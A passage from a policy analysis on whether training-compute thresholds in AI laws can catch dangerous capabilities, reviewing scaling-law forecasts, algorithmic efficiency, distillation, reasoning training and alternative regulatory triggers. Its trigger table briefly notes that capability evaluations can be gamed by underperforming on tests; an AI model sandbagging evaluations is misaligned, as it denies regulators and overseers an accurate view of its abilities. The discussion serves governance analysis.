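They fitted the formula to partly trained versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. It worked on all four tests they tried, but not equally far ahead:

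| Test | Furthest successful forecast, in training compute | Equivalent notice at fourfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 4.3 times | about 13 months |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 3.9 times | about 12 months |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times | about 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | about 6 months |

A year's notice could help an agency prepare its tests, but it is short for a legislature. The forecasts were also fairly imprecise, since one counted as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to a hard programming test, they forecast that Meta's Llama 2 would have to grow from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters before its score began to rise sharply. They equated that growth with a fall in loss of 0.15. At that rate, an error of 0.1 could mean a model two or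 three times as large as forecast. Nobody could check the programming forecast, because Meta never trained such a model on the same data.

The method also requires examples of the ability, so a regulator could use it to forecast a known danger, such as the ability to write malicious software, but not an ability that no one has considered. Snell and colleagues caution that it may fail for models with a different design or models trained by distillation.

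### One company's compute and another's

A different approach avoids training new models altogether. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), collected results for 77 published models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks. Three summary scores captured about 97% of the variation between the models, and the first, a sort of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within each family the relation to compute was close to a straight line:

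S = θ × log C + ν.

Here S is a summary score and C is training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, so each family converts compute into capability at its own rate. In the paper's charts, ten times the compute raised the general score of Llama 2 about four times as much as that of OPT, an earlier family also from Meta. A legal threshold applies to all developers as if θ and ν were the same for everyone.

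Ruan and colleagues then tried to forecast four abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted S-shaped curves to weaker models, most of which could barely do the tasks, and compared the curves with the results of stronger ones. They did this once with training compute as the predictor and once with the summary scores. Converting their squared errors into points on a scale from 0 to 100 gives these typical errors:

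| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from other benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

With more models on the chart, the supposedly sudden jumps became steep but continuous curves. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released in the meantime, so it is less likely that they had simply tuned the curves to fit. They also applied the approach to tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, and predicted GPT-4's score from models that scored much lower.

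This result supports both sides of the legal debate. The abilities were predictable after all, but when the forecast covered several families, training compute predicted them less well than a model's scores on other benchmarks. Those scores can be measured only once the model exists, but a developer that knows its own θ and ν can estimate the scores before training, as the Commission expects of a provider contesting the presumption that early. An outsider who knows only that a new company plans to use 10^25 operations would have much more difficulty estimating them.

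In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified one reason why multiple-choice test scores are hard to predict from compute. The log probability a model assigns to the correct answer correlates strongly with compute. But the correlation weakens as the evaluator converts this value into a probability, compares it with the probabilities of the wrong options, and awards a point only if the correct option is the most probable.

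Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast mainly because of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 30% and the most probable wrong answer 25%, so it earns the point. A larger model gives them 40% and 45%, so it loses the point even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the small model did. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting the probability that larger models will give each wrong option. This particular difficulty comes from the multiple-choice format and wouldn't affect a test of whether a program runs.

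### Newer evidence on unreliable trends

Research since 2025 has been less encouraging about forecasts. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved as loss fell in a way that a simple formula could describe. On the other 28, scores jumped, got worse, rose and fell, fluctuated widely, or showed no trend.

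The 61% of tasks outside the 39% include those where scores fell or wandered, as well as any where models suddenly gained an ability. An S-shaped curve of the kind Ruan and colleagues used may fit some of these tasks where a simpler formula fails, which would make them possible to forecast. Some of the irregularity also came from the experiments. On one reading test, a group of models seemed to show no trend only because their losses were too similar, and a trend appeared across a wider range of models.

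Small changes in method could alter a trend completely, which is more troubling for regulators. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one research group's experiments but improved regularly in another's, although both groups had used some of the same training data. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues conclude that researchers have to check a scaling law in their own setting before relying on it. If they are right, the Commission could not simply apply a published formula to a provider's unfinished model.

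*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) most directly challenges the idea of a fixed danger point. Before training, a developer sets a model's parameters to random numbers and shuffles the training data. A number called the seed determines both the starting parameters and the data order. Most charts show one training run, and so one seed, at each model size. Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of seeds but the same data and settings, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

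At many sizes, some runs learned a method that also worked for longer numbers and others did not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. With only one seed per size, however, this gradual rise can look like a jump. Suppose 20% of runs succeed at one size and 80% at the next. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a failure followed by a success 64% of the time, no change 32% of the time, and an apparent loss of the ability 4% of the time.

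The split remained when the researchers measured loss, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause it. Models with fewer than three layers never learned the general method, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced part of the final layers with random numbers and trained each model further from 80 different seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions in the mixture, the smaller models split into a group that scored near zero and a group that scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the larger models scored at least 25%. The two groups differed mainly in whether the models had relearned how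 to answer in the required format. That skill is quite different from a dangerous ability, and it is uncertain whether frontier models vary as much.

If they do, the probability that a model is dangerous rises with compute, but no amount of compute marks the point at which models become dangerous. A compute threshold can still work as an initial filter, but it doesn't show that models below it are safe. A regulator who has tested one model also can't be sure that a second model, trained in the same way by the same company, has the same capabilities.

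### Work from 2026

Some of the apparent unreliability may reflect careless experiments. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that scaling laws for loss often break down in small models mostly because of the choice of training settings, such as how strongly the computer adjusts the parameters after each batch. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they found no usable law. With 64 a law became visible, and with 256 it was accurate, even though the models they fitted it to had only 4 to 34 million parameters. The choice of settings mattered less in larger models. The share of settings that came close to the best possible result rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

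This improves the first link between compute and danger, which is the link from compute to loss. For the next link, from loss to capability, the researchers rely on earlier work finding that models with the same loss have the same capabilities if they learned from the same data. Competing companies use different data, so the finding is more useful to a developer than to a regulator comparing developers. It may also hold better for broad averages than for a single skill that models are just starting to learn, since Zhao and colleagues' runs used the same data and still split into two groups.

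*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows training compute in a simple way under controlled conditions, but that the trend frequently breaks down in realistic ones. One reason is that post-training can make models with similar compute perform very differently. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes replacing fixed formulas with a neural network, but still describes predicting test performance reliably as a challenge.

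The laboratory results favour supporters of compute thresholds. A company that keeps its data and methods constant can expect more compute to bring more capability, and can forecast a good part of the gain. But thresholds apply to the market, where the results favour critics. There, the Commission deals with many companies that change their data and methods with every release.

### A steady index and sudden scores

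Recent progress at the frontier can look different depending on what one measures. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks. Its best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. This is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch measured for the period since September 2024.

Scores on individual tests have risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive tasks, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. In cybersecurity, which is closer to what the laws are about, the UK AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that models were doing better on its tasks than the earlier trend implied.

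An index of overall capability can rise steadily even when scores on individual tests jump. Suppose there are ten tests of increasing difficulty, and models go from 0 to 100% on each within six months, one test after another. Each test shows a sudden jump, but the average of all ten rises by a steady 10 points every six months. Epoch's index smooths out individual jumps in a similar way, though it is not a simple average. A regulator may be able to use a steady index to forecast that models will be more capable next year, but not whether they will be able to attack a power grid. The index's pace can also change, and Epoch found that it rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

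All of these series track change over time rather than over training compute. Developers may have used more compute between March and September 2026, but they could also have changed their data, their post-training and the software around the model. Anyone who extended the March trend in ARC-AGI-3 scores would have been badly surprised, but the scores don't show whether a compute threshold would have helped, because that depends on what caused the rise. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The model and its training compute were the same in both tests.

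## How much capability comes from sources other than training compute

The software around GPT-6 Astra raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points without adding to its training compute. The larger and more common such gains are, the more often a compute threshold will miss dangerous models. Developers can also get more capability by training more efficiently, training on a stronger model's outputs, using reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason, or letting it compute for longer when it answers.

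### How quickly training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers find better model designs, training methods or data. To measure the rise, researchers have to compare models from different years, but most benchmarks are useful only briefly because early models score close to zero and models released a year or two later score close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, which lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same method.

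They then related capability to training compute with the formula

S = k × ln C + b.

Here S is a model's capability, C its training compute, k the rate at which capability rises with compute, and b the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama models, which share methods and data within each generation, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls every year by a factor of

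e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

This figure is very uncertain because k comes from only three generations of Llama, with four models in each. The original Llama gives a factor of 5, Llama 2 gives 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. Across the three, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1 (no improvement) to 50. They left out distilled models, so the figure doesn't include most of what developers gain by copying stronger models.

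A rough estimate from the same numbers is that a little over half of recent progress came from something other than training compute. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have improved them by about 0.3 with compute held constant. Because k is uncertain, the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to about nine tenths.

Other estimates vary just as much. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho, the study's lead author, gave a personal best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. Unlike most published estimates, his is meant to include post-training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× a year from the falling price of running open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware, but running a model is not the same as training it. At the high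 end is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. It considers only models that reached some level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. It therefore measures how quickly developers can reproduce an existing capability, which is what matters to a regulator worried about known dangers.

For a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today, these rates have the following consequences:

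| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 10 times | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^22 |

In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^25 operations of computing cost about $7 million. At the same prices, 3.7 × 10^23 operations would cost about $260,000 and 4.6 × 10^22 about $32,000. A small firm, and perhaps a determined individual, could then afford a capability that only large companies could afford before.

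But the smallest numbers in the table may be too pessimistic, because some improvements work mainly in large training runs. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older type of network at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If many improvements behave like this, a developer with little compute gets less out of them than the yearly averages suggest. The experiments used very small models, so it is uncertain whether the pattern continues at the scale of the legal thresholds. Ho thinks much of the measured progress also comes from better data, including text that other models wrote.

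### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a large one assigns to each possible next token. Developers also use the word loosely for training on a stronger model's text. Either way, the small model benefits from a training run that its developer doesn't have to repeat, and the European rules don't count that run towards the small model's training compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI.

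More recent results are less dramatic but concern far more capable models. DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to train several versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares R1 with these versions on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American school students. R1 solved 80% of the problems, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen solved 73%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one solved 29%. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the three models scored 72%, 62% and 34%.

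About 4 billion tokens of R1's output can be enough for this kind of training. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the Commission's shortcut gives 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the European threshold and far below the one-third limit for modifying someone else's model.

Distillation spreads existing capabilities and is unlikely to produce new ones, because somebody has to train the stronger model first. Small copies also lose more performance on tasks that require broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that a developer can come close to frontier performance across many tasks with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for a single narrow skill, and on one mathematics benchmark it was several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for regulators because someone who wants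 to misuse a model may need it to have only one narrow skill.

Anyone can collect training text from a publicly available model, though companies could protect their models by restricting access. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as the R1 example required.

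### DeepSeek as a test case

DeepSeek's own models show how far a developer can get below the European threshold. The company released V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is a third of the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the American one.

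A month later DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3's pre-trained base further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers software can check, such as sums with a known result, and the training makes reasoning that led to right answers more likely. R1-Zero, an experimental version trained from the base with reinforcement learning alone, rose from 10% to 71% on AIME over 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as the base model. That would raise the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 4 × 10^24, which matches Epoch's estimate for R1.

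R1 was close to the frontier when it came out. OpenAI had introduced its first reasoning model, o1, four months earlier, and o1's best version scored 77% on GPQA compared with R1's 72%. Epoch's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 operations, ten times as many as for R1. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered o1 but missed R1, which scored nearly as well on this test.

Later models show the same pattern. The figures below are from Epoch AI, and the scores are on its Capabilities Index:

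| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

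Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below the European threshold but scored 22 points more than GPT-4, which is above it. xAI's Grok 4 was probably trained with more than 80 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, but their scores are too close to tell which is better. These comparisons are stronger evidence for Hooker's relevance argument than her own 2024 examples, because the models are on different sides of an actual legal threshold and the table compares them by operations instead of parameters.

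The European threshold would have missed Kimi K2.5, a very capable model, but it wasn't the first model to reach that level. Kimi K2.5 scored between OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, so it was six to nine months behind the best models. Regulators could have spent that time learning what models of its quality can do.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

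Heim and Koessler left post-training out of the count partly because it usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. This was a fair description of the industry in mid-2024. Epoch AI similarly reports that pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Reasoning models changed these proportions within months.

The compute for reasoning training then grew about tenfold every three to five months. At that pace, reasoning training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after two tenfold increases, or six to ten months, if pre-training compute stayed the same. Such growth can't last long, because reasoning training soon takes up most of the compute budget and can then grow only as fast as that budget.

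Reasoning training also seems to give more capability per operation than further pre-training does. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA. The best version of o1, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o, scored 77%, although the additional training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch believes that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Some of o1's gain, however, came from letting it think for longer before answering.

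This helps to explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new techniques let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a company that spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping post-training at $2 million.

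Applying these post-training techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required many more experiments and a large supply of suitable training problems, and rivals were already ahead of OpenAI in programming. OpenAI therefore took a smaller model and extended its post-training as far as it could in the time available. To continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 training operations, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*.

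Epoch speculatively estimates that GPT-5 was trained with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the 10^26 in the Californian and New York laws. If the estimate is right, a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered the most capable model of its time. Grok 4, released a month earlier, exceeded 10^26 but scored lower on Epoch's index.

Training compute also explains little of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose from 1.60 to 2.65. GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, which with k at 0.168 accounts for about 0.19 units, or less than a fifth of the rise. The rest came from better methods and data and from longer reasoning when the model answers. This calculation is rough because k comes from another company's models and OpenAI has not confirmed the compute figures.

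These cases contradict the claim that new capabilities always appear first in the largest training runs. They are easier to reconcile with the claim that they appear first at the best-resourced companies. GPT-5's final training run was not the largest, but OpenAI is one of the best-resourced developers in the world. Its spending on computing for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and much of that went on experiments that don't count toward any threshold.

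Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary. It thought OpenAI's next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to scale up reinforcement learning and had the chips to do it. If so, GPT-5 was an exception during a change of method, and the largest training runs may again produce the most capable models.

### Computing for longer at the moment of use

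A trained model can often do better if it uses more compute to answer. It can write out a long chain of reasoning, or attempt a problem many times so that the user can keep the most common answer or one that passes a check. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 10,000-token answer from R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, takes about 7 × 10^14 operations. A thousand such answers take less than a millionth of the compute used to train V3.

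Ansari gives the hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations if the model answers at once, but only 10^24 if it can reason for longer or try repeatedly. The real reduction probably varies a good deal from task to task. Repeated attempts help most where success is easy to recognise, as in hacking.

Tools also make models more capable. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with tools than without them, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes the underlying model much better at programming by connecting it to other software and data. Both kinds of improvement can come after release, from people who have never trained a model.

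Inference compute is a limited problem for a threshold that only has to rank models. The largest models can also reason for longer and use tools, and Ruiloba Portilla found that models with more training compute stayed ahead at any given inference budget. It is a bigger problem for a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger, because what people can do with a model depends on how much they spend on inference after its release, when its training compute is already settled.

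### Who benefits from better methods

Better methods help the leading developers as well as those trying to catch up. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, through which more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, through which everyone gets more out of the compute they have. The performance effect lets developers with the most compute use the same advance to reach capabilities that nobody has had before. Lennart Heim also made this argument with Koessler, so the paper is a fuller version of it rather than independent support.

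The formula for capability shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a leading developer has R times as much compute as a follower, both use the same methods, and efficiency improves by a factor of g a year. If the follower's compute stays the same, the time it needs to match the leader's present model is

ln R / ln g years.

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs about two years to match the leader's current capabilities if efficiency triples every year, and about 15 months if it improves sixfold every year. By then the leader has also advanced. A threshold set between their compute levels would cover every new capability when it first appears, but not when the follower reaches it one or two years later.

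Real followers seem to catch up faster. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. An earlier edition reported three months. The delay seems to be longer for more dangerous skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October 2026 that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, which developers cannot train for.

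These delays are shorter than the formula suggests, presumably because followers also increase their compute and train on the leaders' outputs. The delays do not directly show how far models below a threshold lag behind, because an open model can be large enough to exceed it. The open models with compute estimates in Epoch's table, the latest from January 2026, mostly used between 4 and 6 × 10^24 operations, a little below the European threshold. The table has no estimates for newer open models such as Kimi K2.6.

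Epoch AI doubts that clever methods can fully make up for having a tenth of the compute. Companies with a lot of compute can run more experiments, which use most of their compute, and many of the most important innovations, including the Transformer and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Large companies can also copy small ones, especially if the small ones publish their models. These advantages make it likely that the leaders will stay ahead, but followers can still reach the same capability later. In *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, Epoch expects any frontier capability to be widely available without restrictions in less than a year.

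The public evidence on dangerous skills is thinner. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks later Moonshot released a model that rivalled the leading American ones on key benchmarks. Those benchmarks may not measure the cyber skills Amodei had in mind, so the release doesn't show that he was wrong.

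### Gradual erosion and sudden changes of method

Heim and Koessler expected the relation between compute and risk to change only gradually. If efficiency rises gradually, a regulator can keep up by dividing the threshold by the efficiency gain each year, but nobody knows how large that gain is. Ho thinks the gain is likely between 2 and 50 times a year, so after two years the regulator should divide the original threshold by between 4 and 2,500. The error from a wrong estimate would build up slowly, however, and new measurements could correct it.

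A threshold is harder to adjust for a sudden change of method than for steady progress. If reasoning training reduces the pre-training a model needs by a factor of ten, that equals about two years of progress if efficiency triples each year, or 15 months if it grows sixfold. For a time, some developers use the new method and others don't, so no single threshold works for both kinds of model. Suppose an older kind of model becomes dangerous at 10^25 operations and a reasoning model at 10^24. A threshold of 10^25 misses many dangerous reasoning models, while one of 10^24 also covers harmless older models.

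A single compute threshold can work again once the whole industry has adopted the new method. Adoption can be quick, as when several companies released reasoning models within months of o1. But a legislature would probably need longer to notice the change and amend a law, and even the Commission, which can amend the threshold itself, would first need evidence of what the new threshold should be.

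Epoch AI thinks that periodically updating the threshold, which could work if pre-training were simply becoming more efficient, is probably not enough. Developers can now divide their compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the models that judge answers during training. An operation in one of these may add much more capability than an operation in another, so two developers could use the same total compute and produce models of very different quality. Regulators can't reliably correct for this by weighting each stage differently, because nobody has yet worked out how much each one contributes.

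Ho and colleagues found that someone who extended the trend in the best models' capabilities over time in September 2024, just as reasoning models appeared, would have only slightly underestimated progress over the following year. A regulator relying on training compute would have predicted progress less accurately, because capabilities kept rising while the training compute of the leading models grew much more slowly than before.

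### No compute estimates for the newest models

Outsiders can't check whether the largest training runs produce the most capable models today, because they lack reliable compute figures for the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's table gives no figures for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative. Until someone publishes a reliable figure for GPT-6 Astra, outsiders also can't check Epoch's prediction that OpenAI would return to larger training runs.

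The same gap makes it hard to count how many models exceed each threshold. In July 2024, Hooker knew of a handful of models above 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Grok 4 have since joined them, and Grok 4 has probably passed 10^26 as well. A count based on public estimates would be too low because it would leave out every model that has no public estimate. The Commission should have better information, because providers have to report their estimated compute when they notify it of a model above 10^25. But it won't automatically have figures for models below the threshold, which it would need to find out how many dangerous ones it is missing.

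### What people could do with small models

Some harms may not require a model near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) studied models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, many of which can run on a good home computer. A conventional model of that size would need more than 55 trillion training tokens, several times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used, to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations, so nearly all of these models are below it.

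Puri, a researcher at RAND, examined more than 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Hooker had also used. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. He also estimated how much computing power someone would need to recreate real campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images with AI, including automated posting about Brexit. Ten NVIDIA V100 chips, an older type that he says would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, could run any of them.

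The study measures the computation needed to run models, not to train them, and doesn't prove that small models would do these jobs well. Puri acknowledges this and adds that developers may have tuned their models to do well on the leaderboard. But he cites other research in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than people, so at least some of the campaigns seem feasible.

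Lowering the compute threshold would be a poor answer to these harms. Puri found that ordinary tasks such as predicting protein structures or transcribing customers' calls took more computing power than any of the campaigns, so a limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous and would leave them partly to other laws. That is reasonable for fraud and fake images, which are serious but which the police and courts already handle. Relying on other laws would be much less reassuring if small models became able to help with biological weapons, which Puri's simulations did not cover.

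## Whether other triggers cope better with surprise jumps

A law could select AI models by test results, the number of users or the developer's budget instead of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by a working group that Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, sorts the options into properties of the developer, the cost of training, properties of the model, and the model's impact on the public. It advises legislators to choose whichever kind fits the aim of the rule. An ideal trigger for catching surprising capabilities would let a company know before training whether the law covers its model, catch both sharp jumps and jumps that come from new methods, and be hard to game.

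In the table, a trigger catches a jump if the law's duties already apply to the model when the jump occurs, or begin soon afterwards.

| Trigger | Known before training? | Catches a sharp jump? | Catches a compute-independent jump? | How easy is it to game? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, as an estimate | Yes, above the threshold | Only in models that exceed the threshold anyway | Fairly hard, apart from distillation and false reports |
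| Capability evaluations | No, only as a forecast | Yes, if a test covers the ability | Yes, if a test covers the ability | Easy, by choosing tests or underperforming |
| Effective compute | No | Only if the performance measure behind it shows the jump | Yes, once someone has measured the gain | As easy as the performance measure |
| Top few percent on an index of several measures | Only roughly, since the rank depends on other models | If the index gives the ability enough weight | If the index gives the ability enough weight | Harder than a single test, but near-copies can crowd the top |
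| Number of users | No | Only in models that are already popular | Only in models that are already popular | Hard to hide a popular product, but hard to count users exactly |
| Developer's spending or revenue | Yes | Yes, at any company the law covers | Yes, at any company the law covers | By splitting up the company, which courts can often see through |

Training compute is harder to game than its critics suggest, because a company that uses less of it usually gets a weaker model. But Ansari lists four ways around it from earlier research: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that someone has already trained, and using more compute for inference. All four are ordinary engineering, so a company can end up below the threshold without meaning to evade it. False reports are a separate problem. According to Ansari, the revoked American executive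 order showed that cloud companies could report large training runs, but nobody has tested how accurate such reports are when a customer wants to deceive.

### Testing for the danger itself

Capability evaluations measure what regulators care about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal agency define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to the risks, and keep the definition up to date. Such a definition could have covered DeepSeek's R1, which was below the European compute threshold but close to the best models of its time.

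But a capability trigger needs a working model and a test for the right ability. Evaluators test whether a model can help with pathogens or break into computers because someone thought of those dangers. If a model acquires a dangerous ability that nobody thought of, it can pass every test without triggering the duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international power to pause dangerous training, keeps compute as the main trigger for this reason and would use evaluations to adjust the compute threshold over time.

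But when a compute threshold triggers an evaluation, the evaluation can miss the same ability. The threshold has an advantage only if it also triggers duties that work without anyone knowing what the danger is, such as protecting the model against theft and reporting incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* explains that incident reporting suits surprises because a regulator can define an incident by its result, such as injury or financial loss, without listing every possible cause in advance. However, some harm must usually happen first, and people often fail to report it. Compliance has been low even with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

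A capability trigger can also discourage developers from investigating their models, because finding a dangerous ability would bring them under regulation. Dean Ball, who criticised compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional, makes this point with Ramakrishnan in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). Discouraging investigation is particularly harmful while the public relies on developers for most of what it knows about these models. Under a compute threshold, a company has to run the tests whatever it expects to find. The problem would be smaller if an independent body ran the tests. But that body would need access to every model that might be dangerous, which would require some way to identify those models.

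General benchmarks are easier to agree on than tests for particular dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of general benchmarks. This definition works well when a new method makes a small model better at everything, but poorly for narrow abilities. The paper warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores.

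Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better methods, seems to be a compromise between counting operations and testing capabilities. Heim and Koessler explain that the size of the adjustment depends on how one measures performance. Suppose a new method has the same effect as doubling compute when performance is measured by loss, but the same effect as multiplying it by twenty when performance is measured by hard mathematics problems. A model trained with 10^25 operations then has an effective compute of either 2 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, and a threshold of 10^26 covers it only on the second measure. Loss changes smoothly but is no better a guide to danger than training compute. Benchmark scores are closer to real uses, though they can jump.

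Someone also has to decide how much help the model may have during the test, such as whether it may reason step by step. Heim and Koessler hope that researchers will eventually agree on a standard basket of benchmarks, much as economists agree on GDP per capita, but for now they recommend effective compute only for companies' internal use. For a regulator facing an unfamiliar method, effective compute is a capability test expressed in different units, because nobody knows how much the method improves a model until someone has tested one that uses it.

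### Ranking models against one another

Hooker would replace the fixed threshold with a ranking. Regulators would score the models released each year on an index and examine the top 5 to 10%. The index could include compute, tests for specific dangers such as help with biological weapons, and ratings of answers to open-ended questions. She would group models of the same kind, so biological models, for example, would be ranked against each other. The cut-off would rise automatically as models improve. Regulators would also have a predictable amount of work each year, which Hooker thinks would help the new government safety institutes build expertise.

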